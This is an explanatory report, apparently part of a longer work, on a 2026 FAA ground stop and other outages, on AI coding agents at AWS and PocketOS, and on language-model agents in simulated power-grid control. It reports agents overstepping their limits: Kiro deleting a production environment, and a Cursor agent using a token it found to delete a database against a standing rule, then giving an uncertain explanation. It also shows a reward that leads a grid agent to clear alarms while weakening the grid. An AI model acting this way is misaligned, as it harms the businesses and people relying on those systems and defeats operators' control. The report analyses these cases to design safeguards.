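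On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been replacing old copper connections with optical fibre. The work required a new type of router, which directs network traffic and also translates between the FAA's older equipment and its newer digital equipment.

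Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the events to a congressional committee on 1 December. A technician had tried and failed to install the router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November and had difficulty again. He did not know that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. According to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, Bedford told the committee that the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which spread from there across the network.

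The FAA measured about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Modern equipment can handle hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. But many of the network's other routers were 25 years old, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026), and the attempts overwhelmed them. Radio and radar connections became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. Both the primary and the backup lines had problems, so the backups protected controllers less than they normally would.

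Controllers at the Indianapolis centre, a long way from the cause, were the first to notice the problem when they had trouble talking to flight crews. Technicians then searched the whole country and found two sources, the router in Arkansas and another in Amarillo, Texas. The Amarillo router had been in service for about three weeks and had also begun to flood the network when the Arkansas one came on. L3Harris blocked both sites and the network became stable.

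The trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that the FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 and lifted it at 8:15. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA does not attribute all of them to the stop. All of the approximately 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

Officials could order the stop within 24 minutes because they did not need to know what was wrong first. Air traffic, like the futures market in 2010, can safely stop new activity. Aircraft on the ground stay there, and controllers land the others using whatever radio and radar still work. The halt was expensive, but it prevented the network failure from causing an accident.

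### Different accounts of the same flood

L3Harris gave a different explanation the evening before Bedford's testimony. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, notes that the company did not name the two types. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the maker of the new router, insisted that its device had worked exactly as the installer configured it. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that HPE also said it was not the manufacturer L3Harris had asked for the change.

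At a Senate hearing on 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy agreed with HPE that the router was sound, and said L3Harris had configured and placed it in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. He also admitted the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate and complained that L3Harris had not handed over the network logs. L3Harris said FAA officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November.

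Circulating messages can multiply quickly. If each pass around a loop in the network turns each message into two, one message becomes 1,024 after ten passes. In the branching calculation, this means λ is 2. This example is only an illustration, because investigators have not published the actual path of the messages.

The explanations may be consistent with each other. Two kinds of router could have been incompatible from the start, with no visible effect until a faulty line and a forced configuration exposed the problem. Bedford spoke of "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. But his findings were still preliminary, and everyone who has offered an account has money or reputation at stake. None of the explanations accounts for why the Texas router worked properly for three weeks, or why 68 earlier installations caused no trouble. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University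 of Illinois, told reporters that nobody had adequately explained what was different this time.

### Whether AI was involved

People suspected AI because the FAA had extended an AI-powered planning system called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. According to WSVN's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, a team near Washington uses SMART to analyse flight schedules, weather and other data, and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers for consideration. SMART therefore does not control traffic itself. Officials and the system's supplier said it had no connection with the failure.

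Bedford told reporters on 14 November that the FAA saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". He said this before anyone had established the cause, which limits its weight, but nothing in the later testimony about the router and the fibre line contradicted it.

Microsoft had a large outage of its own on 12 November and also ruled out AI agents as a cause. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* summarises the company's preliminary report. A software defect had been present in Microsoft's network gateways since July. About 14% of the gateway capacity was already out of service for another reason, which would raise the traffic on each remaining gateway by about 16%. A routine transfer of Microsoft Teams traffic then added to the load, and some gateways stopped responding. The system redirected their traffic to the others, and at the worst point more than 80%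 of the gateways were unresponsive.

Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said on 18 November that his team had compared the recent outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. According to MeriTalk, he concluded that outages were "up a little bit" but not significantly. This gives some reason not to infer a new cause from two such failures in two days. However, a national ground stop and a small website failure each add one to a count of outages, so the largest failures could still be becoming worse.

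### What an agent would need to cause the same failures

An agent would not have needed unusual permissions to cause any of these failures. Companies already give the permissions in the second column below to automated programs or individual technicians.

| Failure | Permission | Staged rollout | Rate limit | Automatic rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Publish configuration files to all customers | Would have stopped it at the first ring | Helps if it limits machines per hour | Fails if crashed machines must download the correction |
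| AWS | Apply and delete DNS plans for one service in one region | Unlikely to reveal a rare problem of timing | Would have eased the backlog and the health-check failures | Restores the address but not the leases |
| FAA | Configure a router at one remote site | Did not reveal the problem in 68 earlier installations | Would probably have contained the flood | Might have ended it early by disconnecting the new router |

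An AI agent in CrowdStrike's position would need only one command to cause a similar failure. Suppose a security company tells the agent to get protection against a new attack to customers as fast as possible. The agent writes a detection pattern, sees that all the tests pass, and publishes it. If the pattern has a fault that the tests missed, it could disrupt customers' systems because they gave the vendor access, even though they never gave the agent access and most would not know it existed.

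An agent with write access to a directory could cause a failure like the one at AWS. It might read the current plan, spend a minute working out which entries are out of date, and then delete one that another program had put back into use during that minute. In Arkansas, an agent assigned to complete an installation would see an error message and look for a way around it, as an experienced technician did after his first attempt failed and the second also gave him trouble. An agent trained to finish tasks might do this more readily, and at many sites on the same day.

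One or two commands were enough to start each failure, so limiting an agent to ten commands an hour would have prevented none of them. A useful limit restricts what a command can reach or remove, such as the number of machines that receive a file in an hour, the share of capacity that health checks may withdraw, or the number of connection attempts that a router accepts from one neighbour. The last of these, enforced automatically at the neighbouring device, would have been enough to protect the old FAA routers, and nobody would have had to search the country for the source first. Engineers would have to measure normal traffic and the most that the weakest router can handle, then set the limit between the two.

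Staged rollout works well when a fault shows itself on almost every machine and stays there. If a share *f* of installations has the fault, the chance that the first *n* reveal it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

In the CrowdStrike case, *f* was close to 1 for running Windows machines with the affected sensor, so even a tiny first ring would have revealed the fault. For router installations, *f* could be much lower. The FAA had tested the router for a year before installation began, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. L3Harris had installed about 400 of more than 3,600 planned routers, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* counts 69 of those installed as operational. If one installation in 50 were dangerous, the chance of 68 successes in a row would be 0.98^68, or about 25%, and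 the full programme would contain about 72 dangerous installations. This calculation assumes that sites are independent and alike, which they probably were not, but it shows that a long run of successes can leave a small but dangerous failure rate undetected.

A more serious weakness of staging is that it limits harm only when a faulty machine harms only itself. A crashed computer in the first ring doesn't affect the second ring, but the router in Arkansas disrupted centres all over the country, so a first ring containing only that router would not have contained the damage. Equipment that can disrupt other machines has to be tested on a separate network, or behind a barrier that limits what it can send.

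Automatic rollback has to run where the failure cannot disable it. A computer could keep its last working configuration file and return to it after two failed starts, without contacting CrowdStrike. A router could disconnect itself unless someone confirms within ten minutes that the network is healthy. Neither method would fix a metastable failure, in which restoring the old settings does not shorten the queue. AWS restored the correct addresses at 2:25 a.m. but still needed people to limit the incoming work.

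These safeguards also fail if the agent can override them. If it sees only one update or one router, it can seem reasonable to skip the first ring for an urgent security update or to force a configuration onto a router that won't accept it. The company could reserve the override for a person who can see the rest of the network. In El Dorado, that would have meant keeping the old copper line in use for another few days while someone tested the fibre.

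## Two outages involving AI agents with production access

In December 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted parts of live computer services while doing ordinary maintenance. Engineers call these live services "production" systems, as distinct from the "staging" copies on which they test changes. The December outage happened inside AWS and caused little visible harm. The April outage, at PocketOS, an American start-up that makes software for car rental firms, disrupted many small businesses for a weekend.

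### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, can carry out changes as well as suggest them. The Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's summary, the tool determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

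Deleting an environment, meaning a set of servers and their settings, is normal in cloud computing. Engineers often describe the environment in a file, and a program can use that file to rebuild it. Deleting and rebuilding a test copy can be the quickest way to clear a stubborn fault, and nobody else notices. This may work just as well on a production system, but customers have no service until the rebuild is finished.

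Amazon says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. GeekWire places that region in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources, as Amazon's public statement gives no duration. Amazon told Reuters that the event was "brief", The Standard reports.

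The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon, which leaves open what happened there.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database. Most of the public detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some credentials did not match.

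According to Crane, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this, it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and the database was gone nine seconds later.

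The backups also seemed to be gone, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. It also corrects the account of the backups, which only looked unavailable because the command had removed them from the records that customers see. Railway kept further copies at another site and recovered all the data. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

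MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* puts the disruption at more than 30 hours. The data had been missing for that long when Crane wrote his post. By then he was running a partial service from the old backup, but the full data took about three days to come back.

Crane is the only source for the staging task, the purpose of the token, the nine seconds and the scenes at the rental counters. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The agent's reason for the deletion is even less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that an account that relies on the agent's own diagnosis is not fully reliable. A language model can write a plausible reason for a past action whether or not that reason influenced it,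 though the agent's explanation does fit the events.

The same text quotes one of the agent's standing instructions, which forbade destructive commands in git (a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them. The rule did not mention storage volumes. A person would probably see that its purpose covered them, and the agent later said so, but nothing in Railway's system enforced the rule.

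### User error or AI error

Amazon blames the December outage on user error. Its engineers had misconfigured a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on, and Amazon argues that the same mistake was possible with any developer tool or with manual commands. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said the permissions had been broader than expected. If that is right, the fix is to correct the permissions. Amazon has also made peer review mandatory for production access.

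Critics put more weight on the agent's choice to delete. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention. *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that Amazon's rebuttal confirms the core of the story while playing it down, and objects to treating an agent's decision as if a person had made it.

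This criticism rests on context that an engineer has and an agent may lack. An engineer about to delete a production environment knows that customers are using it, may remember the last outage, and expects to be held responsible for the next one. Any of these can make a person stop and ask a colleague. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about PocketOS, writing that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when a system treats them alike, but an agent often does not. He offers no data for this, and his company had an interest in drawing attention to the agent's role. Amazon had the opposite interest in its own case because it sells such tools.

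The two positions concern different parts of the same sum. If *n* is the number of production changes in a year, *p* the chance that a change is a destructive mistake, and *D* the average damage from such a mistake, the expected yearly damage is

*n* × *p* × *D*

Permissions limit *D*. The critics mostly talk about *p*, though neither side gives a figure for it, but *n* matters too. If an engineer makes 20 production changes a week and one in 10,000 is a destructive mistake, the engineer would make about one such mistake every ten years. An equally careful agent making 500 changes a week would make 26,000 a year, including two or three destructive mistakes. Even if Amazon is right that an agent is no more error-prone than a person, the agent could still cause 25 times as many accidents.

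Narrower permissions reduce the damage whoever is at fault, so they are the obvious place to start. But some maintenance requires the power to delete production systems. For that work *p* still matters, and someone has to check before anything is deleted. At AWS, the usual approval step had not applied, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

### How an agent gets more access than its task needs

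Kiro worked with a role that was too broad, while the PocketOS agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use. The permissions granted for its staging task did not include deleting the production database. An agent's blast radius includes everything it can do with any password or token it can read, whether or not its owner meant it to use that credential. If an engineer at a utility keeps a control-system login in a text file, an agent that tidies documents on the same laptop may have operational control.

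Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but that this option was not obvious when they created a token, and that Crane ended up with one that covered his whole account. Both may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what a token could do, so that one made for web domains could never delete data. Either limit should have been enough to prevent this deletion.

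Railway's rules for deleting a volume also differed between people and programs. A person using the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while a program's command through the API took effect at once. This made some sense when the programs were fixed scripts. An agent improvises as a person does, but it can delete volumes through the API, where nobody expected a deletion to need undoing.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane says he alerted the company within ten minutes, so under the new rule more than 47 hours would have remained to reverse the deletion, though the service might still have stopped until somebody did so. Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a newer interface with a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". That seems too strong, because an agent that finds an old token on the disk can still bypass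 the interface.

This kind of delay works because a computer can keep data for two days after someone asks to delete it, but grid operators who open a breaker on a loaded line have no time to reverse the decision before it takes effect.

### Why neither outage spread

| | Kiro at AWS | Cursor at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Resolve an issue in a production system | Finish a routine staging task |
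| Action | Delete the environment and rebuild it | Delete a storage volume to fix a credential mismatch |
| Access | A role with overly broad permissions | A token for the whole hosting account |
| Missing check | Approval by a second person | Confirmation or delay for deletions through the API |
| Limit on the spread | Other AWS services could run without Cost Explorer | Rental firms could work by hand from other records |

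The agents' restraint played no part in this. According to the published accounts, each agent carried out the deletion it had chosen, and nobody intervened in time. At PocketOS, anyone trying to intervene would have had nine seconds at most, and Crane had no reason to be watching.

If Cost Explorer stops, customers' servers keep running and adding charges, but customers can't see the total until later. The DynamoDB fault of October 2025 was much shorter but did far more damage because so many other services relied on that database. The same permissions error on a more central service could have caused a major outage, even if the agent acted no more recklessly than Kiro.

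The PocketOS deletion spread one step, to businesses that had never dealt with the agent or with Railway. Crane writes that some of them could not operate without his software. The damage went no further mainly because a person at the counter could look up an email and hand over a car. The payment company and the calendar providers also held separate copies of much of the information. A warehouse or port that took its instructions automatically from such a database would have no clerk to work around the loss. It would stop or, worse, keep operating on records three months out of date.

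### Later incidents

Several later deletions followed the same pattern, and the damage was apparently limited to the systems' owners. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar allegation by a developer using Claude Code. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased months of work. OpenAI's agents did reach another organisation's systems in July 2026, at the AI platform Hugging Face, but they intruded rather than using access the owner had granted.

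In the widest disruption involving an AI agent, the agent only gave advice. Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour outage in which customers could not check out or see prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems during an outage that month, according to Fortune (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document.

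Amazon disputes the pattern, saying that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error have "broader impact" than it should have. Amazon does not say in its statement which incident this was, so it may not have been the six-hour one.

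By Amazon's account, a person stood between the agent and the equipment, as at the "advise" level in the three-line corridor, and the bad advice still took effect. The engineer could have rejected it, but would have needed a reason to doubt the wiki. Roytburg reports that a senior executive told staff Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. The company denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Adding friction only to AI-assisted changes would miss part of the problem, because an engineer who read the same outdated page without an agent could make the same mistake.

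## Language-model agents in simulated grid control rooms

Simulators let researchers give an agent full control of a power grid without risking anyone's electricity supply. The first large experiments used programs that learned by trial and error, and since 2025 several groups have tried language models. These agents often clear the current alarms, but most of the experiments don't test how the grid would respond to the next failure, which a cascade depends on.

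### Competitions to run a power network

The French grid operator RTE and its partners have held a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 round, in which each program ran a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. The program could rearrange the connections between lines, which cost little, or change the output of power stations, which cost more. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, so failures could cascade. The run ended as soon as any customers lost power.

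On one of the two tracks, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the other, the share of renewable energy varied. An immediate blackout scored −100, and a program that did nothing scored 0. Finishing the week earned 80 points, and lower operating costs earned up to 20 more.

Most of the leading teams used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. The Chinese company Baidu won both tracks with a program rewarded only for how long the grid survived. It scored 59 on the track with the opponent, where the organisers' rule-based program scored 25. On the renewables track it scored 51, and second place went, with 49, to a much simpler program that used no learning and tried out a fixed list of 200 switching actions in the simulator. The top ten programs on each track all simulated their actions before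 taking them, including those that had learned from experience.

Every program the organisers analysed failed to finish the same 9 of the 24 test weeks on the first track and the same 7 on the second. Most of the failures on the first track came in winter, when demand was high. Nobody earned any of the points for lower costs.

Researchers continued to use the competition grids. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) combines a language model with reinforcement learning on one with 36 substations, and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) applies a method inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero.

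### Grid-Agent: clearing violations in a sandbox

In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses the actions itself. The system divides the work among five agents. The first lists violations, such as overloaded lines, voltages outside the permitted range and disconnected nodes. The second, a language model, writes a plan, and the third carries it out on a copy of the simulated grid. The fourth recalculates the power flows and reverses the plan if it did not improve the grid, and the fifth writes a summary.

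The planner may open or close switches, add batteries and cut off some customers, in that order of preference. In the simulation it can place a new battery wherever one would help, but operators in a real control room can use only existing batteries.

Six models took the planner's role in turn, on networks of about 15, 30 and 69 nodes with up to 29 violations at once. Four, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cleared every violation in every scenario. The two smallest models succeeded in 63% and 44% of cases and did worst on the largest network. The weakest model hardly ever cut off customers, which may explain why it failed in scenarios that required this step, known as load shedding.

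A 100% success rate on seven scenarios is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues call the system an exploration and leave the comparison with conventional optimisation software to later work. That comparison seems worth making because, in the 2020 competition, a method using a list of 200 actions and a simulator did nearly as well as the winner.

### GridDebugAgent: 39 failures on three networks

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) report less success with a harder set of problems. Their GridDebugAgent, built on the older model GPT-4o, can adjust generators, cut demand, switch lines and change voltage settings. After each action it recalculates the power flows with conventional software, and it can repeat this cycle up to 50 times.

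The agent needs that software because language models are poor at calculating power flows themselves. In another test in the same paper, GPT-5.5 calculated the flows on a 118-node network without a solver, and its answers were off by an average of 99 MW per line.

Each of the three networks had 13 scenarios, one of which was the unmodified network. The others included lost lines, sudden changes in demand, and four cases in which the software found no steady state, which can mean that the voltage would collapse.

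| Network | Fully repaired | Fewer violations than before | Violations before and after | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 8 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 48 → 8 | 13.0 |
| 30 nodes | 6 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 128 → 67 | – |
| 57 nodes | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 321 → 162 | 42.5 |

The agent repaired 17 of the 39 cases and cut violations by about half. A simpler version, which had to propose one action without testing it, repaired three cases and left 475 of the 497 violations in place. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing actions and trying again. On larger networks the agent more often reached its limit of 50 cycles before finishing, so a higher limit or a newer model might improve the result.

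The published figures don't show whether unsuccessful agents left the grid as it was or damaged it further, which matters for the question of cascades. Twelve cases did not end with fewer violations. Four of them, all on the 57-node network, ended without a steady state, and these may be the same four that started without one. The other eight ended with at least as many violations as before, but Rojas and colleagues don't report how many got worse.

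An agent can reduce the number of violations while making the grid less safe. Suppose it starts with five lines at 101% of their ratings and ends with one line at 160%. The lower count is scored as an improvement, but the relay on the remaining overloaded line may now disconnect it at once. Grid-Agent reverses plans that make the grid worse, so when it fails, it should mostly leave the grid unimproved rather than damage it, provided that its measure of "worse" is good and its copy of the grid is accurate.

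The agent's explanations may also be unreliable. In one repair on the 14-node network, GridDebugAgent disconnected a line as instructed, found high voltage at two nodes and corrected it by changing the settings of two generators. It then attributed the high voltage to the disconnection. Another example in the same paper shows the same voltages at those nodes with every line in service, so the diagnosis was probably wrong, although the repair worked. An operator who believed the explanation might look for the cause in the wrong place next time.

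### Searching for dangerous pairs of failures

An agent that only advises operators can do harm by overlooking a danger. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported claim that an unsafe grid is secure. They tested whether agents could find the worst pairs of line or transformer failures on a 39-node network. The network has 46 such connections that can fail, which makes

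46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs

An agent could calculate the effects of only 80 pairs of line failures, and then had to name the 20 most severe. Severity depended on how much the failures overloaded other lines and whether they split the network.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Check the pairs of lines with the highest load before the failure | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
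| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The best method in the table is a one-line rule that every agent could use as a tool. GPT-5.5 could have found about ten of the 20 pairs by following that tool's ranking, but it found six on average. Its results also varied widely between the eight versions of the network. It did better at finding a single very severe pair. The worst pair it found was on average 96% as severe as the true worst.

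The other failures were ordinary. Mistral-Nemo stopped after an average of 28 calculations. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of eight runs. The agents could also change the output of power stations to make the grid safer, but no language model tried. A fixed script that changed the output reduced average severity by 7.7%.

*PowerBench* (2026) points to a related weakness. Several recent models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled with questions about several devices, often after retrieving the right evidence. The finding is relevant to cascades, although the benchmark involves no grid controls.

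### A cleared alarm that hides lost security

A hypothetical example shows how an agent can succeed by the usual measure but leave the grid in danger. Three lines, each rated at 100 MW, again supply a city, but this time one is direct and the other two are detours three times as long. Current divides in inverse proportion to the impedance of each route, so the direct line carries 60% of the power and each detour carries 20%. An alarm sounds when a line exceeds 100% of its rating. Operators have several minutes to act if the load is between 100% and 150%, but relays disconnect the line immediately above 150%.

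The city draws 180 MW. The direct line carries 108 MW and sets off an alarm, while the detours carry 36 MW each. The agent has two simple remedies. It can switch off the direct line, which moves the power to the detours, or start a generator in the city that supplies 15 MW.

| | Load on direct line and detours (MW) | Alarms | Highest load after losing one detour (MW) | Single line failures that black out the city |
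|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 108, 36, 36 | 1 | 135 | 0 |
| Direct line switched off | 0, 90, 90 | 0 | 180 | 2 |
| Local generator started | 99, 33, 33 | 0 | 124 | 0 |

Both remedies clear the alarm. After the switching, however, the loss of either detour would put 180 MW on the last line, and its relay would disconnect it at once. Before the agent acted, the same failure would have put 135 MW on the direct line, which would have left the operators time to reduce the load. The grid was in better condition with the alarm than without it. (A strict operator would start about 47 MW of local generation, so that no line would exceed its rating even after a failure.)

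Suppose the agent's reward is

*r* = violations before − violations after − cost of the action

Switching off a line clears one violation at almost no cost, so it earns a reward of nearly 1. Using the generator also clears one violation but burns fuel, so it earns less. An agent that learned from this reward would learn to switch off the line, and would do so more reliably the better it learned.

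Grid-Agent's published criteria have the same gap. Its instructions put switching first, and it checks for violations in the grid's state after the plan is applied. Both detours are within their ratings, so the plan would pass. Similar measures are common in newer work. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses the share of nodes with the wrong voltage and the line overloads in the grid's present state.

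Baidu's reward for survival is better in this respect. An agent that switched off the direct line would lose the game whenever the competition's opponent hit one of the detours, and could learn to avoid the mistake. Without an opponent, the lesson would come too rarely. If each detour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the agent could switch off the direct line in 100 separate one-day trials and see no blackout with a probability of

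0.998^100 ≈ 82%

A more direct solution is to count the single failures that the grid could not survive and subtract any increase in that count from the reward. In the example, switching then earns 1 − 2 = −1 and the generator still earns almost 1. Grid-Agent's network is small, with 30 nodes and 41 lines, so checking the loss of each line would take 41 more power-flow calculations per plan, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

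*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that already runs such an N-1 check routinely, though for planning rather than live control. The agent studies whether a new power station or customer can connect to the grid. By default, it rejects a project only if the project causes new failures. If the grid would already have failed after losing a certain line, a project that makes that failure worse can still pass, unless the user switches on an additional test. The details of a security check can therefore matter as much as its presence, including for checks between an agent and a live grid.

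### What the simulations leave out

The networks in these tests are small. The largest one on which a language model had to find and carry out repairs has 69 nodes, while Italy's 380 kV network alone had 310 in 2003. The fall in GridDebugAgent's repair rate from 62% to 23% suggests that network size affects the rate, but three data points from one old model are too few to predict the rate on a national grid.

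Almost all the simulators also calculate a steady state, meaning the flows and voltages after everything has settled. They leave out oscillations and the loss of synchronism that came at the end of the Iberian cascade. PowerAgentBench-SS uses a simplified calculation without voltages or reactive power, so a cascade like Spain's could not occur in it. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) does test agents on studies of how a grid behaves over time, including a task to find faults in the models that engineers use for such studies. However, its tasks are still analysis and don't involve operating a grid.

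Grid-Agent and GridDebugAgent also omit protection. If a line is overloaded after a plan, they list the overload, but no relay responds. The competition simulator does disconnect overloaded lines, which makes it more relevant to cascades than most of the newer tests. But its score is a poor measure of a cascade's size, because the game ends the same way whether one substation or the whole grid loses power.

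Two reinforcement-learning studies simulate the spread of failures in more detail. In *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026), each cascade starts with the failure of at least two lines. Power flows shift and the most overloaded line disconnects, and these two steps repeat until no more lines fail. The agent can intervene by switching lines. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2025) also lets its agent act in each round of the cascade. Replacing the agent in either simulator with a language model would directly test whether the model shortens or lengthens cascades.

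Such an experiment would have to run in real time. In Grid-Agent, the fastest successful model took just under 6 seconds on average to reach a solution, and the larger ones took more than 16. In the 22 seconds that Spain had after the Granada trip, a larger model could have completed one plan, and that plan would have been based on data from before most of the disconnections. During the slow hour in Ohio, a 16-second delay would not have mattered. If these agents can help during a cascade, they will probably do so in a slow early phase like Ohio's.

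The age of the models also limits the conclusions. GridDebugAgent ran on GPT-4o and Grid-Agent on models from the first half of 2025, and even GPT-5.5 had successors by the autumn of 2026. Newer models may well repair more cases and search more efficiently. But greater capability alone would not prevent the mistake with the direct line, because under that reward it is the correct choice.

### Neighbouring agents and other industries

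Tests in which separate agents run neighbouring areas would most closely match the three-line corridor, where two agents were each right about their own data. Grid-Agent's five agents instead take turns on one copy of one grid. For larger networks, Zhang, Saber and their co-authors propose regional agents that deal with local violations and send summaries to a central coordinator, but they have not tested this. The design would depend heavily on what the summaries include. In the corridor, the missing fact was that one line was out for maintenance, and a short summary might well omit that.

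*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) divides control of one simulated grid among several learning programs. The simulator, which comes from the French competitions, allows a change at only one substation in each step because simultaneous changes "may cause unpredictable interactions and instabilities". The rule is sensible for a competition, but it excludes the kind of accident that several independent agents are most likely to cause. Researchers could drop the rule, give each of two agents half of the network and data a few minutes old, and count the single failures that the grid could no longer withstand.

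Results from grids do not transfer easily to factories or logistics, because a warehouse's stocks delay the effects of a mistake and a chemical reactor can keep heating up after every command has stopped. Tests for such settings are under development. Xia (2026) reports in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that the US Department of Energy has released a testbed for agents that work with operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Xia also cites a simulated nuclear control room in which people could deliberately mislead teams of language-model operators into losing critical safety functions. Al-Refai and colleagues found a gap between benchmarks and operational needs in all four fields they surveyed, including power, robotics and communication networks. Each field would need different tests to close that gap. A test for a reactor, for example,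 has to measure the heat still building up after the agent has cleared its alarm.

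## Safety envelopes and hard interlocks around an AI controller

An operator can use an AI controller without fully trusting it if something simpler can overrule it in time. Engineers have long taken this approach with autopilots, chemical reactors and human operators. They define a safety envelope, the set of states and actions within which a controller may operate, and have a separate mechanism enforce it. One method is runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it before it crosses a limit. Another is a hard interlock, a physical or separately wired safeguard that blocks an action regardless of what the control software commands.

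A suitable safety envelope would have stopped the simulated agent from switching off the direct line to the city, whatever its reward. A better reward might also have prevented this.

### The Simplex architecture

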